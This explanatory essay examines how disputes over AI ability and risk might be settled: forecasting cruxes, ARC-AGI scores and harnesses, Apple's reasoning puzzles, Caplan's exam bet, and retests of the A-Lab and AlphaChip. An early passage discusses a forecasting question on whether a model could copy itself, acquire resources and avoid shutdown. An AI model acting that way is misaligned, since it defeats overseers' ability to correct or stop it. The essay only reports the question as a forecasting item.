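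The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study of 22 people. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent many hours reading and debating, but neither moved substantially towards the other.

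The journalist Dylan Matthews argues, in an article excerpted by Ethical Psychology, that if the problem had been a lack of exposure to new information and contrary opinions, so much exposure would have changed people's views more.

Participants also searched together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Each crux had to have an answer by 2030 so that it would be useful soon. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that answer turned out to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute used these conditional forecasts to calculate how useful each question was, and has published the forecasts and its code in *adversarial-collab*.

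A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose the question is whether an AI will pass a test of dangerous abilities by 2030.

| | Chance of a pass | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a pass | Risk after no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 30% | 20% | 34% | 14% |
| Skeptic | 5% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.07% |

The concerned participant expects the answer to change their forecast by 8.4 percentage points on average (0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6), while the skeptic expects a change of less than 0.1. The question seems valuable to the concerned participant, but the answer may not bring the two closer together. If no AI passes, the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14, and if one does, it grows to 33. The institute therefore needed separate measures of how much an answer would inform people and how much it would reduce their disagreement.

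The real cruxes did little to reduce the disagreement. Resolving one of the strongest would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

The skeptics' low initial estimates made a better result difficult. A person's belief before a test should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. So if a result would raise a skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 10%, they can give that result at most a 1.2% chance beforehand. Someone this confident may be able to name evidence that would change their mind, while thinking it very unlikely that the test will produce it.

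The concerned participants had more room to change their estimates, but a few years without harm would not reassure them much, because someone who fears systems that nobody has built yet can see nothing go wrong by 2030 and still worry about 2080.

The wording of questions also caused trouble. One prominent question asked whether, before 2030, an organization that tests AI models would find that one could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A reader commenting on a post by the Forecasting Research Institute asked how hard this was meant to be. The model might only have to start a new copy when another is switched off, or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. The reader thought breaking in would take a team of human engineers. If the two sides had different versions in mind, a positive finding would lead to another dispute.

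The groups were much closer about the distant future. Skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. These effects included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this agreement. It suggests that much of the dispute is over how soon and in what way AI will become dangerous, rather than whether it ever could.

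The institute called its 2024 report an exploration of the method's "potential and pitfalls". The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers only to its "limits". That may be too pessimistic, because the participants learned, without waiting until 2030, roughly how little their best questions would resolve. The Cogitate researchers had no comparable estimate before they scanned anyone.

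### Agreeing about the next few years

In April 2025 two widely read publications gave opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

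*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by proponents of the two views named in its title. Both sides say that AI systems may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both outcomes could occur without favoring either view.

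Their real disagreement is about what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that do virtually everything people do at least as well, but faster and cheaper. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

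The two sides also read the same benchmark scores differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think an AI could beat people on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer. *AI 2027* also accepts a gap between scores and useful work, but a smaller one. A higher score can't settle this unless the two sides first agree on how to measure the useful work.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. The other side's median dates don't commit it to a similar concession. Suppose a forecaster gives strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. If 2033 passes without it, the chance of it not arriving this century should rise only to 40%, because outcomes that had a 50% chance have been ruled out. The forecaster would have good reason to be less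 confident, but could still expect strong AGI to arrive eventually.

A reader commenting under the statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The authors had said they were working on metrics to distinguish the two futures before either arrives. But Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

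A later argument over the accuracy of *AI 2027* shows why the choice of metric matters. The forecasters reported that events were moving about 65% as fast as they had predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts cited this figure, but argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI would speed up AI software research. By the forecasters' own estimate, that speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The forecast looks somewhat early by the first measure and badly wrong by the second. The two camps would have had less to argue about if they had agreed on the main measure when the forecast came out.

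### What a decision would require

The two sides could probably have settled the staring dispute. They expected different results from an experiment they could finish, and both accepted skin measurements as evidence. But they still needed to agree on which direction the effect should take, how motivated the experimenter had to be, and what would make either side give up its position.

Suppose the researchers had agreed before the third study that Schlitz would greet and stare at every participant, that she would start a session only if she rated her motivation above a set level, and that the claim would pass only if staring raised arousal. If the true effect were as large as in the second study, the claim would have a 90% chance of passing with 97 participants. A false claim would pass 2.5% of the time.

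| | Before | After one pass | After two passes | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent's belief | 80% | 99% | More than 99% | 29% | 4% |
| Skeptic's belief | 1% | 27% | 93% | 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |

One study would not settle the dispute, because a reasonable skeptic would still doubt the effect after a pass, and a proponent could still give it a better than one-in-four chance after a failure. Wiseman and Schlitz could agree that Wiseman would concede after two passes, that Schlitz would concede after two failures, and that a split would leave the matter open. An effect of the expected size would pass both studies 81% of the time, and a false claim would do so less than once in a thousand attempts.

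This rule works only if both sides keep to the assumptions they agreed on. If Schlitz said after two failures that the chamber's steel walls had blocked the effect, she would need to run a new study for the objection to count.

Disputes about AI's future are much harder to fit into such a rule, because the two sides may expect nearly the same things for years. They can try to find a narrower claim on which their predictions differ sooner. For example, each side could forecast how much AI tools will speed up research at a particular laboratory next year, and an arbiter with access to the laboratory could measure the speedup by a method both had accepted. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as research output and how to estimate what the staff would have done without the tools.

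Settling that claim would not necessarily settle the larger one. A skeptic could accept that research had sped up a great deal and still expect the need for real-world testing to slow everything else down. The Cogitate proponents kept their theories for a similar reason after some of their predictions failed. Before they start, the two camps could therefore say how much the narrow result would change their view of the larger question. If it would hardly change their view, they should look for another test.

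Claims about existing data, like those in the study of income and happiness, are easier to settle because nobody has to wait for the evidence or trust an opponent's equipment.

A government can also adopt some policies without first deciding which side of the dispute is right. Kapoor and colleagues disagree about whether strong AGI is a few years or many decades away, but they agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate the systems, and that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

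## Tests of AI abilities designed by skeptics

Skeptics working alone designed some of the best-known tests of language models, and the developers could object only after the results were out.

### Chollet's puzzles

In his influential paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a task reveals little about intelligence, because with enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. A program can beat every human at chess yet be unable to learn checkers. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. He expected language models to do badly at this because, in his view, they mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from the text they trained on.

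His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small grids of colored squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles helps little. The rules draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

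For several years the results supported Chollet. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%.

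ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Early scores were a few percent, but the best systems scored above 50% before the end of the year.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of grids to fill in. Players get no instructions, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organization that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan their moves. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model loses points for taking more actions than that.

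When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% for Astra the same day.

### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses, and the argument over which to use had begun about five weeks earlier. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%, although it could beat the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's standard harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

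OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning. When the record grew too long, this version replaced the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

Developers have an obvious motive to blame the harness when their model fails, but this complaint is more credible than most because OpenAI tested it by changing the harness while keeping the model the same.

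ARC Prize then tested Astra with both its standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tried six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
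| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly measures whether a model happens to write useful notes.

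TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same features switched on, so most of the remaining improvement probably came from the model, unless the public games that Sol played are much harder than the private ones that Astra played. Still, a more elaborate harness can raise scores a great deal. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

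The right score to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The first reason is good, but the Provider Adapter is a fairer test of whether an AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The human players could remember their reasoning between moves, and any developer who uses OpenAI's models can switch these features on.

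ARC Prize did change its position on one point. Before the launch, it had predicted that models would keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged that frontier models no longer fit the prediction. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score from now on.

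ARC Prize has not accepted that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of life does not. That is a fair reason, but it means that no score could have established that Astra was AGI, though a low score could have counted heavily against the claim.

### Apple's towers and river crossings

Reasoning models, such as o3, write out a long chain of thought before answering. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suspected that this reasoning was shallower than the models' scores suggested. The usual tests draw on mathematics and programming problems that may have leaked into the training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

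In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

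The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later described the reply as a joke that had gone viral, but its objections can be checked.

The first objection, that the models ran out of space, explains their failures on the largest towers but not why the collapse began at smaller sizes. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model needs about 10 tokens, or word fragments, to write each move, 13 discs take 8,191 moves and about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of about 64,000. But 10 discs take only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

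The second objection is clearly right, because some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat under the rules, so those puzzles would have counted as failures whatever the model wrote.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also argues that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Apple results support this. A model could complete a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, and fail a river crossing that takes 11. The tower can be solved by repeating a simple procedure, while river crossing requires searching for a sequence of moves that breaks no rule.

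The scoring also matters, because one wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong. The table below gives the chance of a perfect solution for two models that make independent errors at a constant rate.

| Discs | Moves | 1 slip in 1,000 moves | 1 slip in 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Less than 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Less than 0.01% |

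A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to fail abruptly between 5 and 10 discs, even though its reasoning stays the same. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and the Apple team did not report how people did on the same puzzles. However, a constant error rate can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. They may have abandoned the problem or, as Lawsen's article suggests, stopped early because a full answer would be too long.

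Later tests partly supported both sides. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages, so that space was less of a problem. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, which supports Apple's position. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large need a boat with at least four seats, which lets a solver repeat one pattern until everyone is across.

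*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reported a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The system gave a model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and caught errors by voting among repeated answers. The result shows that a harness can remove the errors that build up over a long solution, but not that the model could solve the puzzle alone, which is what Apple had tested.

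The narrow questions therefore have reasonably good answers. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without help, and part of the river-crossing result was a mistake. The two sides did not settle the broad question of whether the models really reason, and nobody had agreed beforehand on what a model that reasons should be able to do with a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi.

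### An economics midterm

The economist Bryan Caplan tested his colleague Alex Tabarrok's claim that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm and graded its answers as he would a student's. It got 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan concluded that Tabarrok was wrong and said the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts were picking out the best AI answers.

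Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research organization Epoch AI, was surprised that Caplan found a D so unimpressive. He recounts in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that AI systems could barely understand English ten years earlier. He offered a bet to Caplan, who had won all 24 of his previous bets, and Caplan accepted.

Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades the answers on the scale he uses for students. If it gets an A or A− on at least five, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. If Barnett thinks an exam or grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both bettors accept, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. If the referee throws out more than four exams, the bet is off.

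Caplan was confident because he thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. A commenter on his post replied that anyone who assumes this of every new technology will be right about 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

About two months after the D on Caplan's midterm, OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader of his blog gave it the same exam. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected perhaps a C that year and a B three years later, and he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me."

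Barnett, the proponent, ran the exam separately and graded GPT-4 more harshly than Caplan had, giving it 66, though he was deliberately imitating Caplan's strictness. GPT-4 also answered one true-or-false question "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's, so a mark from a single attempt is partly luck.

Caplan first thought that his blog post, which included the suggested answers, had ended up in the training data. Friends assured him that it had not. He then checked by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a new course that had no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he calls the result "the real deal" and reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class.

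Few skeptics test their own best reason for dismissing a result, as Caplan did with the new exam. If GPT-4 had failed it, he could have kept believing that the model had only memorized the old one.

Caplan did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it gets at least five As out of six 89% of the time. His estimate therefore implied that an AI would get an A on about 90% of his exams. By the spring of 2023 he had changed his mind about AI's ability to pass his exams, though the bet does not have to be settled until 2029.

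Caplan remains skeptical of other claims about AI, and in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* he bets that it will not transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year before then is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it; otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring interest, this is a good bet for Caplan if he thinks the chance of such an upheaval is below one in six. He can make this bet and still believe that an AI can pass an exam, because most jobs don't consist of passing exams.

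Caplan's exam may also have suited GPT-4. It got full marks on two short questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, but 3 out of 10 on a question that required applying supply and demand to the licensing of car mechanics. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester gave GPT-4 questions from recent final exams for second-year students, and it scored 4 out of 90. A similar result on Caplan's exam would have given him no reason to change his mind in 2023.

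### Tests that understate ability

A skeptic who looks for an AI's failures will find some, and can easily make the AI look worse than it is. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2022) warned that researchers who want to counter hype often understate what AI can do. They cite the failures of old models as if current ones shared them, or rely on test questions selected because some model had got them wrong. Bowman argued that this damages researchers' credibility and leaves society less prepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

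The way a skeptic selects questions can greatly affect a test's results. Suppose a model can do 900 out of 1,000 tasks that people find easy, and a skeptic builds a test from the other 100. The model scores 0%. A second model that can also do 900 of the tasks, but shares only half of the first model's failures, scores 50%. The first model looks useless and the second looks like a huge advance, though both can do 90% of the full set of tasks.

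ARC-AGI has a milder form of this problem. ARC Prize wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each version concentrates on what AI systems still do badly. This is a sensible way to guide research, but the 0.50% score from March 2026 measured only that gap. Anyone who read it as a measure of general ability would have badly underestimated the models.

For the same reason, comparing a model's score of 7.8% with 100% exaggerates how far the model is behind an ordinary person. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but its human baseline leaves out players who did not complete a level. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but even if the estimate is somewhat too low, the average tester would still score well below 100%.

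The Apple puzzles understate ability in another way. Every solver eventually fails if a researcher keeps adding discs, so the collapse itself is not surprising. The number of discs at which it happens is more informative, but interpreting it requires a comparison with people or with a simple model of slips. The results also concern models from early 2025, so anyone who cites them in late 2026 as evidence about current models makes the first mistake Bowman describes.

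Caplan avoided most of these problems because he had written his midterm for students and had not picked questions that ChatGPT would miss. The test and the D were fair, but he drew the wrong conclusion, because the grade was poor evidence about what the next model would do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told him that he was like someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it won only 3 games out of 10.

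### Claims that nobody can refute

Proponents can make the opposite error, by claiming so much, or so vaguely, that no skeptic could design a test. In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), the MIT mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that this is true of recent reports that language models make scientific discoveries or have human-level general intelligence. He thinks these reports fall short of Popper's standard of falsifiability in four ways.

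People outside the company that made a model can't search its training data, so they can't tell whether a discovery was already in it. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its result. Researchers usually don't publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much of the idea came from the researchers themselves. They also rarely report failed attempts or what they could have achieved without AI.

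Mossel therefore wants four things to be public: the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and the full transcript. If researchers claim that AI made them more efficient, he also asks them to list who worked on the project, how much effort they put in, and what resources they used.

| Mossel's requirement | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Apple's puzzles | GPT-4 on Caplan's exams |
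|---|---|---|---|
| Public training algorithm | No | Partly for DeepSeek's models, no for Anthropic's | No |
| Public, searchable training data | No | No | No |
| Public model | Paid access only | Yes for DeepSeek's models, paid access for Anthropic's | Paid access only |
| Full transcript | Game replays, without the hidden reasoning | Prompts printed in the paper | Questions and answers printed in full |

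None of the three tests meets all four requirements, but people learned from each that they had been wrong about something. ARC Prize had to give up its prediction about efficiency, and Caplan his forecast. So a claim about an AI can be refutable without all of this disclosure, but it needs a definite prediction and a test that someone else can run.

The requirements are more useful for testing claims of discovery than claims of ability. A claim of discovery is false if the answer was already in the training data. For a claim of ability, a tester can instead write new questions, as Caplan did for his second exam, or keep the questions private, as ARC Prize does. Even for a claim of discovery, searching the training data might not show whether the answer was there. Mossel notes that it could appear in another language or a different formulation, which a search would probably miss.

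His point about changing models is harder to answer. If the company no longer offers the version of ChatGPT that got the D, nobody can check whether that grade was typical or unlucky. A model with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, doesn't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.

He is also right to ask for failed attempts, as the two sets of Astra scores show. Under the Provider Adapter, its six scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so which one OpenAI advertises hardly matters. Under the standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so seeing only the best would give readers a very different impression from seeing them all. Readers can judge this because ARC Prize published every setting. Companies' own figures are harder to check. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI had altered five of the measurements in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. Astra's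 listed rate of made-up answers changed from 4.2% to 2% and back.

Disclosure doesn't make a vague claim testable. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. One skill that an AI can't learn would refute a claim to have built AGI, but no list of successes could prove it, because there is always another skill to try. Skeptics can be just as vague. If "the models don't really reason" is compatible with any score on any puzzle, it can't be tested even if the training data is published. By contrast, Caplan's forecast had a deadline, a grading scale and a pass mark, and after about three months he could see that he would probably lose.

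## Retests of AI results by rival laboratories and outside experts

Researchers who announce an AI result have usually tested it themselves. An outsider who doubts it can reanalyze their data or run the test again, but only with what those researchers have released.

### The A-Lab's new materials

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders and then X-ray the product. Software determines whether the synthesis worked and, if not, changes the recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

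A group of chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London examined all 43 of the A-Lab's products. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that none was new. They were impressed by the robotics and the software that planned the recipes, but thought the A-Lab had misidentified most of its products. It had identified a few others correctly, but chemists had already reported those.

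A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of its atoms. To identify a powder, chemists adjust a model of the structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab had automated this step, but Leeman and colleagues consider it unreliable without a human expert. They found that known compounds, or mixtures of them, better explained the patterns of some products.

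Their other main objection was about disorder. When sodium chloride and potassium chloride form a single crystal, the sodium and potassium atoms share one set of positions at random, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own positions. All the compounds the A-Lab set out to make were ordered, perhaps because disorder takes a lot of computation to model. Leeman and colleagues think about two-thirds of the claimed successes were really disordered versions that chemists already knew.

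Ordering often adds peaks to the X-ray pattern, so a skeptic can look for them. But neighboring elements such as iron and cobalt have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern may look the same whether or not the elements are ordered. An ordered model also has more numbers to adjust, so it may fit slightly better even when it is wrong.

The A-Lab counted a compound as new if it appeared in the Materials Project, a database of known and predicted materials, but not in the standard catalog of known crystals. This assumed that the catalog was reasonably complete. But the catalog omits many disordered compounds, and the Materials Project contains none, so a known disordered material could easily be mistaken for a new ordered one.

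Leeman and colleagues say that anyone claiming a new material should try to refute the claim. A chemist who hopes they have made XYZ from the elements X, Y and Z should check whether XY, XZ, YZ or leftover ingredients would explain the pattern. If so, there is no reason to claim a new material. Checking only for signs of XYZ has the same weakness as the ZAP70 correlation, because a false claim would often pass the test.

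The A-Lab team narrowed its claim of novelty. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science", and they changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. X-rays alone were inconclusive for the other four, which the team no longer counts as successes. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

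The critics won the argument over novelty, but the two sides still disagree widely about identification. The critics say the A-Lab misidentified the vast majority of its products, while the other side says only 4 of 40 are in doubt. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving. The two sides may disagree partly because they define success differently. If the target was an ordered crystal and the powder contains the disordered version, one chemist might say the A-Lab made the right compound and another that it made a known one. Another technique, such as neutron diffraction, could settle some of these cases, since iron and cobalt, for example, scatter neutrons quite differently.

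### Google's chip layouts

A computer chip contains large blocks, many of them memory, called macros. Their positions affect the chip's speed, size and power use. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program could arrange them in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The program, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying things and receiving a score. Scoring a finished chip takes too long, so AlphaChip uses a quick estimate called the proxy cost. In the most recent outside tests, this was

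proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed and congestion how crowded the wiring is. Lower is better.

Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known outside test of Google's AlphaChip. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with older methods. Google had put code online, but according to *Communications of the ACM*, Kahng complained that some of the data and code needed to confirm the results was missing. His group had to work out two hidden parts themselves.

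They concluded that human experts and simulated annealing did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that help. Early on, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then published a critique that combined this test with an unpublished internal Google study, which had also favored annealing. He accused the AlphaChip team of questionable practices such as cherry-picking. The team's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), denies this and says an internal committee had found that the unpublished study's experiments did not support its conclusions. It adds that Markov coauthored that study and was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he had disclosed neither fact.

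*Nature* investigated and published an addendum, which Goldie and colleagues regard as vindication. But an independent expert who had reviewed the original paper retracted a *Nature* commentary praising it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Markov maintained that none of the major concerns had been addressed.

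### Had the critics tested AlphaChip?

Google's more useful objections are to how Kahng's group ran its test. Before AlphaChip arranges a new chip, Google trains it on others, a step called pre-training. Kahng's group skipped this step, which Goldie and colleagues compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. The group also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues add that the group stopped training too early and used test chips based on older manufacturing technology.

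These objections all concern one auxiliary assumption, that the San Diego group had run the method described in *Nature*. If it hadn't, AlphaChip's poor result could have been a false failure, which is another instance of the Duhem-Quine problem. Both sides could cite Google as evidence. Google's published results for Ariane, an open-source processor, showed that an untrained version took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in 6. But the instructions Google released with its code in 2022 said that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper.

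The group responded with a new test, reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. By then Google had released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 blocks from its own chips. Cheng and colleagues tested both that version and one trained from scratch. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added designs in 7-nanometer technology. They kept 8 GPUs because a 2022 Google paper had recommended that setup.

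They also checked the assumption separately. On the only public Google test design, their pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 from Google's own run. A badly installed AlphaChip would be unlikely to score that well, so this check serves the same purpose as the bypass chemicals in the ZAP-70 experiment.

The main comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip did better on total timing delays in more than half of the cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on most final measures in five of six cases.

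The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometer technology show what pre-training contributed.

| Method | Total wire | Proxy cost | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 47.8 m | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 0.878 | 896 |
| Commercial software | 23.1 m | 1.024 | 2.6 |
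| Human expert | 25.9 m | 1.263 | Not applicable |

Google was right that leaving out pre-training could seriously understate AlphaChip's ability. Pre-training cut wire length by 31% in this test, but AlphaChip still did not match simulated annealing. On the largest design, which had 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn without pre-training. Pre-training brought it close to annealing on proxy cost, but annealing used 12% less wire.

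The human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost in the table but the second-shortest wire. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts for one design, Cheng and colleagues found only a weak relationship between proxy cost and the final measurements. AlphaChip may therefore be optimizing the wrong number, and annealing's lead on proxy cost is weaker evidence than its lead on wire length.

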